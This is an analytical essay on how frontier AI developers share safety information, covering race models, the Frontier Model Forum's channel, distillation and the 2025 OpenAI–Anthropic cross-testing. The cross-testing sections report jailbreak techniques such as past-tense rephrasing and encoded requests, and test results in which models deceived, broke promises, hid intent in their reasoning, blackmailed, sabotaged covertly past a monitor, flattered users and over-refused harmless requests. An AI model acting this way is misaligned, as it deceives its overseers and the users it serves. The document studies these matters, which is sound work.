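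A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. The model covers three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's.

When no team has any information, a team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

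When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams don't need to take. A disaster therefore requires a weak team to win, which happens only if every team is weak. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, a leader that is ahead of the second-place team by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%.

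Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | µ = 2, enmity 1 | µ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns. In the first, each increase in knowledge raises the risk. In the second, where the teams are less hostile and gain more from cutting corners, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge. So even this model doesn't imply that rivals should always hide their capabilities from each other.

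The model also gives no reason to withhold jailbreaks. The dangerous information in it is about who is ahead, and a report that a certain kind of prompt defeats safety filters reveals very little about that. A report that an unreleased AI system can carry out a complex cyberattack reveals much more.

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced that assumption with a parameter for how decisive a lead is, in a model of two states competing over a military technology. Their formula gives a state that is 0.2 ahead a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 98% chance when it is 20.

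In a model of technology races between states, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead settles it. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back on safety. The first effect outweighs the second when luck matters more. Whether openness about AI capabilities is dangerous therefore depends partly on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody knows. If leading developers can keep overtaking each other, the case for secrecy is weaker than Armstrong and colleagues suggested.

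Two papers from 2026 model firms that watch each other and respond over time. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and each learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped. If the delays are long, both may race on until disaster, because a firm that stops can't count on the other to stop in time too.

Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. If each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational and not the sort that never stops, faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. This can prevent an outcome in which both would have stopped at once, though even faster detection makes that outcome possible again. A sharing forum could have a similar problem if each member waited for another to send the first report.

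In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that can slow down and speed up again, and that see a rival's internal progress only after a fixed lag. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms don't hold back together, however short the lag, and when it is high enough, they can do so however long the lag. In between, restraint lasts only if the lag is short, because otherwise a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out. This closely resembles the eight-month limit in the sharing example. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

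Both papers are about the pace of development, not whether firms share safety information, and a company can race hard and share at the same time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes conditions in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they can expect to be worse off if they achieve it. A firm in that position would have good reason to want its rivals to be safe, so fierce competition isn't in itself evidence that companies withhold safety information.

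A competitor can also share information in exchange for a rival's restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a pact in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. The pact is self-enforcing because either side would lose its benefits by breaking it. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that a moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A cautious leader might therefore withhold a safety technique that would also help the laggard catch up.

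### Predictions for five kinds of information

The sharing game and the race models suggest that whether a company shares a given kind of safety information depends on what it would lose by telling a rival, what it would gain if the rival became safer, and how likely the rival is to notice that the information was withheld. The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Information | Cost of telling a rival | Value of a safer rival | Chance that silence is noticed | Prediction |
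|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | Low | High | Moderate | Companies share it with little enforcement |
| Jailbreaks | Low to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Companies share it if they expect a long relationship |
| Safety methods | Varies with commercial value | Moderate | Moderate | Companies publish it or keep it |
| Dangerous capabilities | High before release | High | Low before release | Companies share it late or in general terms |
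| The firm's own failures | High | Moderate to high | Low | Companies withhold it unless outsiders already know |

Information about attackers is the easiest to share. If Meta bans a group of hackers, the group can open accounts with OpenAI the next day, and a warning to OpenAI reveals almost nothing about Meta's own models. Adversarial distillation fits the prediction especially well, since a cheap copy of one company's model competes with every developer's models. The main reason for doubt is that a company might be content for attackers to move to a competitor. That is less likely when the harm, such as an attack on a power grid, would lead to restrictions on the whole industry.

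A company takes less risk if it fixes its own model before warning its rivals, so members will probably share mostly jailbreaks they have already fixed in their own models. They also have some chance of noticing when another member withholds one. If an outside researcher publishes an attack that one company's model already resists, the others may wonder how long that company had known about it.

A safety method can be commercially valuable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers helps keep it from giving harmful ones, but it also makes the model more pleasant to use, and a company may not want to explain to a rival how to do it better. A company loses little by giving away methods with little commercial value, and publishing them earns it credit with researchers and potential recruits. That leaves few methods that a company would naturally share with rivals in private rather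 than publish or withhold.

Timing may also affect whether companies share. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a race in which firms choose whether to disclose a success partway through. In the model, knowledge spreads to the rival only if one firm has that success soon after the start. If AI development is similar, companies will share methods more readily early in the race than near its end.

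The race models apply most directly to dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic told OpenAI that an unreleased Anthropic model could design a pathogen, OpenAI could start preparing safeguards, but it would also learn that this is possible and how far Anthropic has come. Companies can avoid revealing some of this by sharing their tests but not their results. A forum might then do a lot of work on how to evaluate models, while its members learn about each other's most worrying results only around the time of release. An outsider who knew when a company made a finding and when its rivals heard of it could test this prediction well.

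A company's own failures are probably the most useful thing it could tell its rivals, who may be about to make the same mistake. But admitting them damages its reputation and may have legal consequences. Suppose that admitting a failure loses the sender 8 instead of 4, is still worth 10 to the rival, and brings the sender 2 because the rival becomes safer. The sender's net loss is 6, and at d = 0.9 the chance that withholding is discovered has to be about 17% a month for sharing to be worthwhile, more than twice what the original example required. For a failure that only a few employees know about, the real chance may be close to zero. If companies regularly reported such failures to each other early, that would be strong evidence that they value each other's safety more than the 2 assumed here.

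## What passes through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has disclosed little about its private channel for sharing safety information. The public evidence is a few short statements by the forum, its director's testimony to Congress and one press investigation. These mostly cover the channel's rules, with very little on what has gone through it.

### The agreement of March 2025

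Before companies exchange safety information, they need to agree on what they may send and what a recipient may do with it. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out such an agreement with experts and lawyers from its member companies, according to its announcement. All the members then signed it, and sharing was limited to them at first.

The forum describes both the agreement and the sharing itself as voluntary, so a company that has signed is probably still free to send nothing. If so, a member could receive reports for years without contributing any.

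A member may share information in three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended working. Jailbreaks are one example. Another is data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the material that a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to get into a frontier model or manipulate it without permission. A report might identify the attackers, their methods or the technical traces they leave behind.
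- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and a model's ability to act on its own.

The agreement is meant for dangers specific to the most advanced models. If Microsoft found that a chatbot treated job applicants unfairly, the finding would be important but outside the agreement's scope.

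The recipient may use what it learns only for certain purposes. In its brief of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve the detection of threats and build up profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training for safety, for instance by generating artificial examples that close a known gap |
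| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including exercises in which testers play the attacker |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Do research that promotes responsible development and makes independent testing possible |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on AI safety and security |
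| Monitoring and detection | Get better at spotting odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

Suppose Amazon's engineers discover misleading examples in a public text dataset that several companies train on. The finding counts as a vulnerability, so they can send it through the channel. Meta's engineers could then find and delete the examples in their own copy. Meta's sales staff could not use the report to tell customers that Amazon's models are unreliable, because none of the nine uses covers marketing.

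If members keep to these limits, a company loses less by admitting a weakness to a rival. The limits are harder to apply to knowledge that helps with both safety and competition. A company that learns to recognise dangerous requests more accurately can also refuse fewer harmless ones, which customers like. The rule on safe development lets a recipient use such knowledge in training, where it would be hard to separate the safety benefit from the commercial one. Engineers also can't forget a rival's report when they return to their ordinary work.

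The forum says it also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and keep them within antitrust law. It says the scope is narrow partly so that the channel brings together the teams that work directly on these risks and gives them information they need, which should keep them taking part. The forum has not published who uses the channel or how often.

Because the text of the agreement is not public, some of its most important terms are unknown. Outsiders do not know who would decide the case if Meta misused Amazon's report, or whether Meta would face any penalty. It is also unclear whether members ever have to report anything. If they had to warn the others within, say, three days of confirming a serious flaw, staying silent would be a breach of contract. Without such a duty, members who suspect a rival of withholding information can do little except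 complain or share less themselves.

The FMF has not published how many exchanges have taken place either. The nearest thing to a count in its public statements is a mention of jailbreak repositories, in the plural, in its February 2026 progress update, so the members have presumably exchanged at least two.

### What the forum says its members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum has made bolder claims since 2025, but its earliest is still the most specific. Before it announced the agreement, the forum had already tried out briefings on work its members had published. Its two examples are Anthropic's publication of several jailbreaks and OpenAI's series of threat intelligence reports, which describe attempts to misuse OpenAI's models. The forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

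The forum named the senders, so either company could have contradicted it. How much the other members learned depends on whether they heard before or after publication. The forum gave no dates, but its phrase "responsible notification" suggests an early warning, since security researchers use similar words for telling an affected company before the public.

The Frontier Model Forum made a much broader claim in February 2026. After listing all three categories of information that the agreement covers, it reported that members had successfully shared this information. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols. It gave no example of members sharing a capability of concern, such as an unreleased model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

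Companies may have shared warnings about dangerous capabilities through the forum, which would have good reason not to publicize them. Still, the examples it chose fit the prediction that companies share jailbreaks more readily than news of dangerous capabilities. If the forum wanted to impress Congress or the public, it could have mentioned an early warning without naming the company or the model.

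The February update also describes joint work on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Someone who asks a model to find the weak points in a program may own it or may want to break into it. Answering all such requests would help attackers, but refusing them all would make the model useless to people who defend computer networks. The FMF used the sharing agreement to develop documents on how models should respond to such requests in biology and computer security, along with sets of test questions.

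This work is probably better evidence of exchange than a meeting would be, because companies can't agree on how a model should respond without revealing at least roughly what limits they set themselves. Outsiders could also examine the test questions if the forum released them and identified what each company had contributed. In February the forum said it planned to publish more about these resources later in the year, but that some of its tools were too sensitive to release, so outsiders may never see the most useful ones.

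In May the Frontier Model Forum went further and said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This is its most important claim, because it is about what recipients did with the information. It is also very hard to check, because the forum did not name any improvement or any company that made one. The phrase could cover anything from adjusting one filter to delaying a release.

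Developers appear to protect their models unevenly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports an outside test of four frontier models in which the same attacks produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against the two strongest. Sharing may have made the weaker models safer than they would otherwise have been, but whatever protected the stronger ones had not spread to all four.

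Meserole's June testimony to a House subcommittee added little about how much the members use the channel. All six were still party to the agreement after more than a year. He also asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. That request is weak evidence that the members use the channel, since legal doubts matter most to companies that want to share something. But trade bodies often ask for legal clarity, and the members would benefit from it even if they had shared very little with each other.

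### The planned pilot with other companies

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that it intended to pilot voluntary information sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. At the end of June, its information-sharing page listed three news items, from March 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, and none announced the start of the pilot. No start was publicly known by early December.

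The forum may have begun a pilot without announcing it. It first reported on the members' own exchanges in February 2026, almost eleven months after announcing the agreement, so it might also wait for results before mentioning a pilot.

The delay matters because attackers can choose which company's model to use. Even if all six members fixed a weakness after a warning through the channel, an attacker could try the same method on a model from a company that never received the warning. A member could contact that company directly, but might then lack the legal arrangements that the forum spent a year preparing.

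### The exchange about copied models

The best-documented exchange between members concerns adversarial distillation, the copying of a rival's model. In an April 2026 article carried by the Hindustan Times, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation attempts, especially by Chinese competitors. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

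The companies want to detect copying, identify who is behind it and stop them. The article compares this with computer security, where firms regularly exchange data on attacks and attackers' methods, but it does not list what the three companies send each other. Such data could help because copying a model takes a great many questions, which an operator could spread over thousands of accounts at several companies. Each company sees only its own share, which may look like ordinary heavy use. If Anthropic recognised that a group of accounts belonged to one operator and described the pattern, OpenAI and Google could search their own records for it.

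This evidence is better than the forum's general statements because it comes partly from outside the forum, names the companies and the subject, and includes confirmation from one of the companies. But there is still no public case of one company warning another on a known date, or of a company closing accounts because of a rival's tip.

The members also have a strong commercial reason to cooperate here. American officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley's AI companies billions of dollars in profit each year, according to a person who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The maker of a copy can charge less than the original developer because it avoids much of the development cost. Most Chinese developers also let anyone download and run their models. The American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, and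 most are counting on customers to pay for access.

In a memo to Congress, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to free-ride on abilities that it and other American companies had developed. In February 2026, Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Meserole argued that distillation is also a safety problem. A distilled copy acquires the original model's abilities but not its developer's safeguards, so hackers working for a foreign state could use it against the United States. If the copier releases the model openly, criminals anywhere can use it too. Meserole concluded that efforts to protect American critical infrastructure, such as water and energy systems, would fail without a parallel effort against distillation.

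Copying a model could plausibly remove its safeguards. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but it can't do either for a copy that runs on somebody else's computer. The copy could in principle learn to refuse dangerous requests as the original does, but the copier can leave the refusals out of its training material.

The objection is that the danger comes from capable models without safeguards, whether or not someone copied them. A model that a Chinese company built by itself could still help a hacker, while a distilled model would take customers from OpenAI even if its safeguards were excellent. The Hindustan Times notes that the American companies have also not shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Without it, Chinese developers might reach the same abilities only a few months later.

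A few months could be valuable to people repairing vulnerable software. A company has little power over what a foreign rival builds by itself, but it can refuse to answer that rival's questions. So the safety argument has some merit, even if the commercial motive is stronger. But because each company stands to profit from this cooperation, it is weak evidence of whether they would share information when doing so would hurt them.

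Even on distillation, the companies exchanged only limited information, according to Bloomberg's sources, because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Distillation also fits poorly within the sharing agreement. The agreement covers unauthorised access to models, but a copier may be a paying customer who breaks the terms of service. It also restricts members to using what they learn for safety and security, a condition that is harder to meet if distillation is mainly a commercial harm. Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

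### A common scale for jailbreaks

Rivals that report jailbreaks to each other also need a way to agree on how serious each one is. A dispute in the summer of 2026 showed how disruptive disagreement can be. Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and the American government restricted exports of both it and the related Mythos, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and Techzine agreed, partly because less capable models could find the same security holes.

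However it was passed on, Amazon's finding about a fellow FMF member ended in a government restriction rather than a private fix. Other members may have concluded that a rival's discovery can lead to a product being taken off the market. That gives them reason to want early private warnings, but also to be careful about what they put in writing about their own models.

Outside researchers have similar disputes with developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes how developers respond to FAR.AI, the non-profit he leads, which tests models for many of them before release. They listen to its reports, but they dispute how severe the problems are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. A competitor may well get the same response, since even a tester with good contacts does.

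When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks. It had developed the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using advanced AI to find and fix software weaknesses. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the idea with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10 and helps companies decide which to repair first.

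In November the FMF proposed its own scale for the same purpose. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the assessor gives a jailbreak 0 to 3 points on each of four components, including how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the jailbreak is, and how easy it is to deploy. The rating combines the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood, and the gain in capability is decisive.

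A harmless example shows why that last rule matters. Suppose a company has told its customer-service chatbot to stay polite, but a customer finds a prompt that makes it write insulting limericks about an imaginary mayor. Anyone can write an insulting limerick, so the capability gain is 0. The scope is narrow and might score 1. The prompt works for anyone who pastes it in, so ease of deployment scores 3. An assessor who averaged these invented scores would rate the jailbreak as a middling problem. If capability gain is the deciding factor, the jailbreak should rightly rank near the bottom.

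A similar question was central to the dispute over Fable 5. A jailbreak that reveals only what weaker models can also find should score low if an assessor compares it with what an attacker could already do with other models, but it looks much more serious if the comparison is with having no AI at all. A common scale will settle such arguments only if everyone uses the same comparison.

The scale could make the private channel more useful, because a team that receives fifty jailbreaks could test the most serious ones first. However, a company rating a flaw in its own model may choose the lower of two defensible scores, and a recipient that runs the jailbreak may be unable to judge how much the answer would help an attacker.

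No developer is publicly known to use the FMF's scale for rating jailbreaks yet. The scale is a draft, open for comment until 21 December 2026, and is not yet ready to be relied on. Its publication doesn't show that members exchange jailbreaks, because they could also use the scale to answer outside researchers or argue with regulators.

### Who pays for the forum and who can check it

The FMF is registered under section 501(c)(6) of the American tax code, as trade associations usually are. American law lets trade associations lobby much more freely than charities, but the FMF has adopted a policy against lobbying. Meserole told the House subcommittee that he would not advocate specific measures.

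He did, however, urge policymakers to clarify the rules on what companies may share. He also urged them to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of building new institutions, arguing that it would be faster to build on existing relationships. That may be true, but the FMF runs one of those channels, so it would benefit if Congress took the advice. Its policy against lobbying does not make it a neutral adviser on how governments should oversee its members.

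Meserole also reported that the forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. The money may well have paid for useful work, but it is a small sum for companies as large as the forum's members.

The main criticism of the FMF is that outsiders cannot judge whether it works. The Future of Life Institute made a version of this criticism in 2025. A sceptic might also ask how many people at the member companies have the forum's work in their job descriptions, or what any of them did differently after one of its workshops. American trade associations generally have to make their yearly tax returns public, so outsiders can learn something about the forum's income, spending and staff, but the returns do not cover whether members share information such as jailbreaks with each other.

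The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to a public reply in its May brief, where it argues that sharing depends on trust. It says companies will stop being candid if they fear that a report will lead to a regulatory penalty, help a competitor or bring a lawsuit. This is a good reason to keep the reports and the senders' names confidential. If Google knew that a newspaper might print its account of a failed safeguard, its lawyers would probably remove everything useful first.

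The argument is much weaker as a defence of publishing no figures at all. Suppose the forum announced that five of its six members had sent 40 reports between them in a year, and that recipients had used these to repair 12 weaknesses. An attacker would learn nothing from these invented figures about how to break a model. The figures might embarrass the member that had sent nothing, if journalists identified it, and the forum might worry that this company would leave.

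Meserole testified that he wanted channels to prioritise meaningful information over volume, and a published count of reports could also encourage trivial ones. The number of repairs would be harder to inflate, especially if the recipient had to confirm each one. In May, the forum promised to publish more updates and lessons from its information sharing over the coming months. No figures on use were publicly known by early December.

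## What rivals learned by testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models with each other's consent, a practice called cross-testing. Unlike the confidential exchange inside the Frontier Model Forum, this produced two long public reports on specific weaknesses in specific models, so outsiders can judge what each company might have learned.

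Both companies have since replaced these models several times over. The results are history, and they say little about current products.

### Who tested what

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests Anthropic ran in June and early July. OpenAI (2025) published a parallel report on the same day, 27 August.

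Each company tested the other's models through the public API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of its own models' safety filters that would have blocked the tests. The testers therefore saw how the models themselves behaved, not what an ordinary user of ChatGPT or the Claude app would have seen.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models tested | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
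| Main subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false answers, deception | Help with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
| Rival's reasoning text | OpenAI could read and quote it | Anthropic could not use tests that depend on it |
| Scoring | Automated graders, with manual checks | Claude models, with manual checks |

Some models write out reasoning text, step by step, before they answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, and the two Claude models can work with or without it. Each company tested only models that its rival had already released. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before the reports came out.

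### What OpenAI found in Claude

Businesses that build on a model give it standing instructions, and users sometimes try to override them. OpenAI hid a password in such instructions and tried to trick each model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got a perfect score. When simulated users spent several turns pressing the models to break their instructions, Claude did slightly better than o3 and beat OpenAI's other models by a wider margin. OpenAI had expected Claude to do well because its testers had developed these conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, then replayed them to Claude unchanged.

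Claude looked weaker against jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions, disguised each in about 20 ways, and scored every model on the most harmful tenth of the attempts. Putting the question in the past tense worked best on Claude. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 would not normally explain how to promote racism, but they listed tactics when asked which ones had worked in the past. OpenAI's o3 resisted this trick better but was more vulnerable to requests in encoded text.

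When OpenAI's staff read the answers themselves, they concluded that most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from mistakes by the automated grader. In one test, a landlord who despised babies and old people asked what to tell tenants instead of admitting this. Opus 4 suggested lawful criteria to apply equally to everyone, and the grader marked the answer as a failure.

In another test, the model had to tutor students in mathematics without giving away answers. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. The most successful attack was a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the teaching. It worked on all but one of the seven model versions.

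OpenAI also measured hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Without web browsing, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often and gave more correct answers, but also more wrong ones. On short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to wrong answers.

As a hypothetical example, a cautious model asked 100 questions might refuse 70, answer 15 correctly and get 15 wrong. A less cautious model might refuse 10, answer 45 correctly and get 45 wrong. Both are right half the time when they answer, but the less cautious model gives three times as many answers, both correct and incorrect.

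OpenAI tested for deceptive behaviour in 13 simulated work settings that it had designed with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. In one, a model can get access to a restricted tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and the testers check whether it breaks the promise. OpenAI ran each setting 100 times per model. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest average rates of deception, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on did worse. Overall, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

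The reasoning text revealed more than the averages. In its reasoning, o3 usually wrote openly that it was about to lie, while Opus 4 tended to avoid words connected with lying even when it went on to mislead. Deception would therefore have been harder to catch by reading Opus 4's reasoning, which is useful for Anthropic to learn from a competitor.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied mostly on an auditing agent, a version of Claude that invents situations and plays the user in conversations with the model under test. The agent used 250 prompts to produce about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored them, in most cases without being told which model was under test.

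The most serious findings concerned misuse. When the standing instructions encouraged compliance, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with tasks such as planning terrorist attacks or making improvised bombs. A direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 and o3 were even more cautious. But o3's caution also led it to refuse harmless requests in about 4% of the conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

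Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user or praise for them. Bowman and colleagues found it to some degree in every model except o3. In the worst cases, models encouraged the apparent delusions of simulated users. The models typically questioned the beliefs at first and suggested getting help, but began encouraging the beliefs after a few turns if the user ignored the advice. This was most common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Even o3 once went along with a simulated cancer patient whose story about a murderous oncologist grew steadily less plausible.

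Anthropic also used fictional scenarios that give a model a chance to blackmail someone. o3 blackmailed the person in 9% of runs and o4-mini did so in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so the figures are not comparable with those for Claude.

In a separate test, models had to complete a harmless task and secretly carry out a harmful one while a second model watched. Claude did this undetected more often than OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which did not preserve the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini from one turn to the next.

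Anthropic had built much of its test software for Claude, and this caused other problems too. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using simulated tools in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the software did not work well with the required connection.

Both companies warned against reading the results as a ranking. Each knew its own models better than the other's, both chose artificially difficult situations, and neither tried to estimate how often such behaviour occurs in real use. Using Claude to judge tests that included Claude could also have biased the results. But Anthropic reported that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own best public models, or better, on most of its tests, so any bias did not hide this unwelcome result.

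Each company had developed many of its tests by looking for faults in its own models. OpenAI built its deception settings largely against its smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around known problems with Claude. Such tests may miss the characteristic faults of a rival's models, making those models look better than they are and limiting how much the rival can learn from the results.

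### What changed afterwards

The findings were specific, which is one condition for substantive exchange. They came with examples, and OpenAI's included the wording of attacks that had worked.

By OpenAI's account, much of the exercise confirmed what it already knew. It said that it had already seen similar strengths in its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. It had also previously reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak. The main addition it described was a set of unusual situations, such as whistleblowing and spiritual conversations, that it had not emphasised in its own testing.

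Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, but did not say which ones. The past-tense jailbreak and Opus 4's evasive reasoning are plausible candidates, though Anthropic may already have known about both.

The clearest gains were in the tests themselves. OpenAI re-examined some of its evaluations and found that its automated grader made more mistakes with Claude's careful answers than with answers from OpenAI's models. Anthropic said the work showed it many ways to improve its own tests. A company that tests only its own models can easily build tests that don't work on others.

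It is much harder to show that either company changed a model because of the other. OpenAI reported large improvements in GPT-5 on misuse, sycophancy and hallucination. It partly credited a new training technique for the progress on misuse, and said it was already working on sycophancy. GPT-5 came out only about a month after the tests ended. Anthropic found that its next model, Opus 4.1, was significantly better on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy, but did not credit OpenAI. Both companies might well have made the same changes anyway.

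Still, this is the best public evidence that rival frontier developers have exchanged safety findings. It names both parties, and anyone can read the results. The arrangement also got around companies' reluctance to disclose their own failures. OpenAI only had to let Anthropic test its models and publish what it found, including that GPT-4.1 would help plan an attack.

The companies gave up less by that agreement than they might have, because the models were already on sale and outside researchers could have found many of the same faults. OpenAI had also launched a successor by the time the reports appeared. The companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. It is not publicly known whether either asked the other to leave anything out.

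### Access on a rival's terms

Earlier in August, news broke that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which relayed reporting by WIRED, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic also complained that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before the launch of GPT-5.

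Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or to train a competing model without its approval. Anthropic called OpenAI's conduct a direct violation of those terms. OpenAI replied, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, that testing other companies' systems is "industry standard" for measuring progress and improving safety. Anthropic then said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

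The exception for safety evaluations is hard to apply. Suppose OpenAI sends Claude 500 messages from imaginary users who mention self-harm. This is a safety evaluation if OpenAI uses the answers to compare how safely the models handle such users, but if it uses Claude's best answers to guide improvements to GPT-5, it is arguably using Claude to build a competing product. Anthropic can't tell which is happening, because the messages are identical in both cases and it can't see what OpenAI does with the replies.

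A company that tests a rival's model depends on the rival's goodwill, because the rival writes the terms of access, decides whether the tester has broken them, and can close the account. Ordinary customer access also would not include relaxed safeguards. There is no sign that Anthropic used its terms to suppress criticism, and both companies published their findings as planned. But a company could use the same power to avoid an embarrassing test.

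A later dispute ended in a negotiated contract. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, that it would stop supplying models to SpaceX's coding tool because it was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that in December the two companies agreed to continue, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. The deal was commercial and unrelated to safety testing, but it suggests that competitors can settle such worries in advance if both want the arrangement badly enough.

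### No known repeat

OpenAI and Anthropic called their exercise a pilot. As of early December 2026, no two frontier developers were publicly known to have completed another.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have come close to a new agreement to test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the talks on 21 September 2026. The agreement would have been legally binding, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept the data it obtained in testing.

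Accounts differ on whether the talks continued. Mint described them as ongoing. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, also described them as ongoing and added that the details could change. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. His article is weak evidence on its own because it is on an investment site and relies on another outlet's summary of the reporting, but the word "neared" in the original headline fits his version better.

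One reason such a deal might fail, according to Ehsan, is the risk of adversarial distillation, since a tester collects many of the model's answers. The ban on keeping data seems intended to address this risk, but it could also make the testing less useful if it prevented a company from checking a year later whether its rival's new model still made the old mistakes.

The other explanation is legal liability. Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar, said that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had warned it of a danger. A written warning would help future plaintiffs show that the company had known about the danger. This benefits the public because it makes the warning harder to ignore, but a company's lawyers may conclude that it is safer never to receive one.

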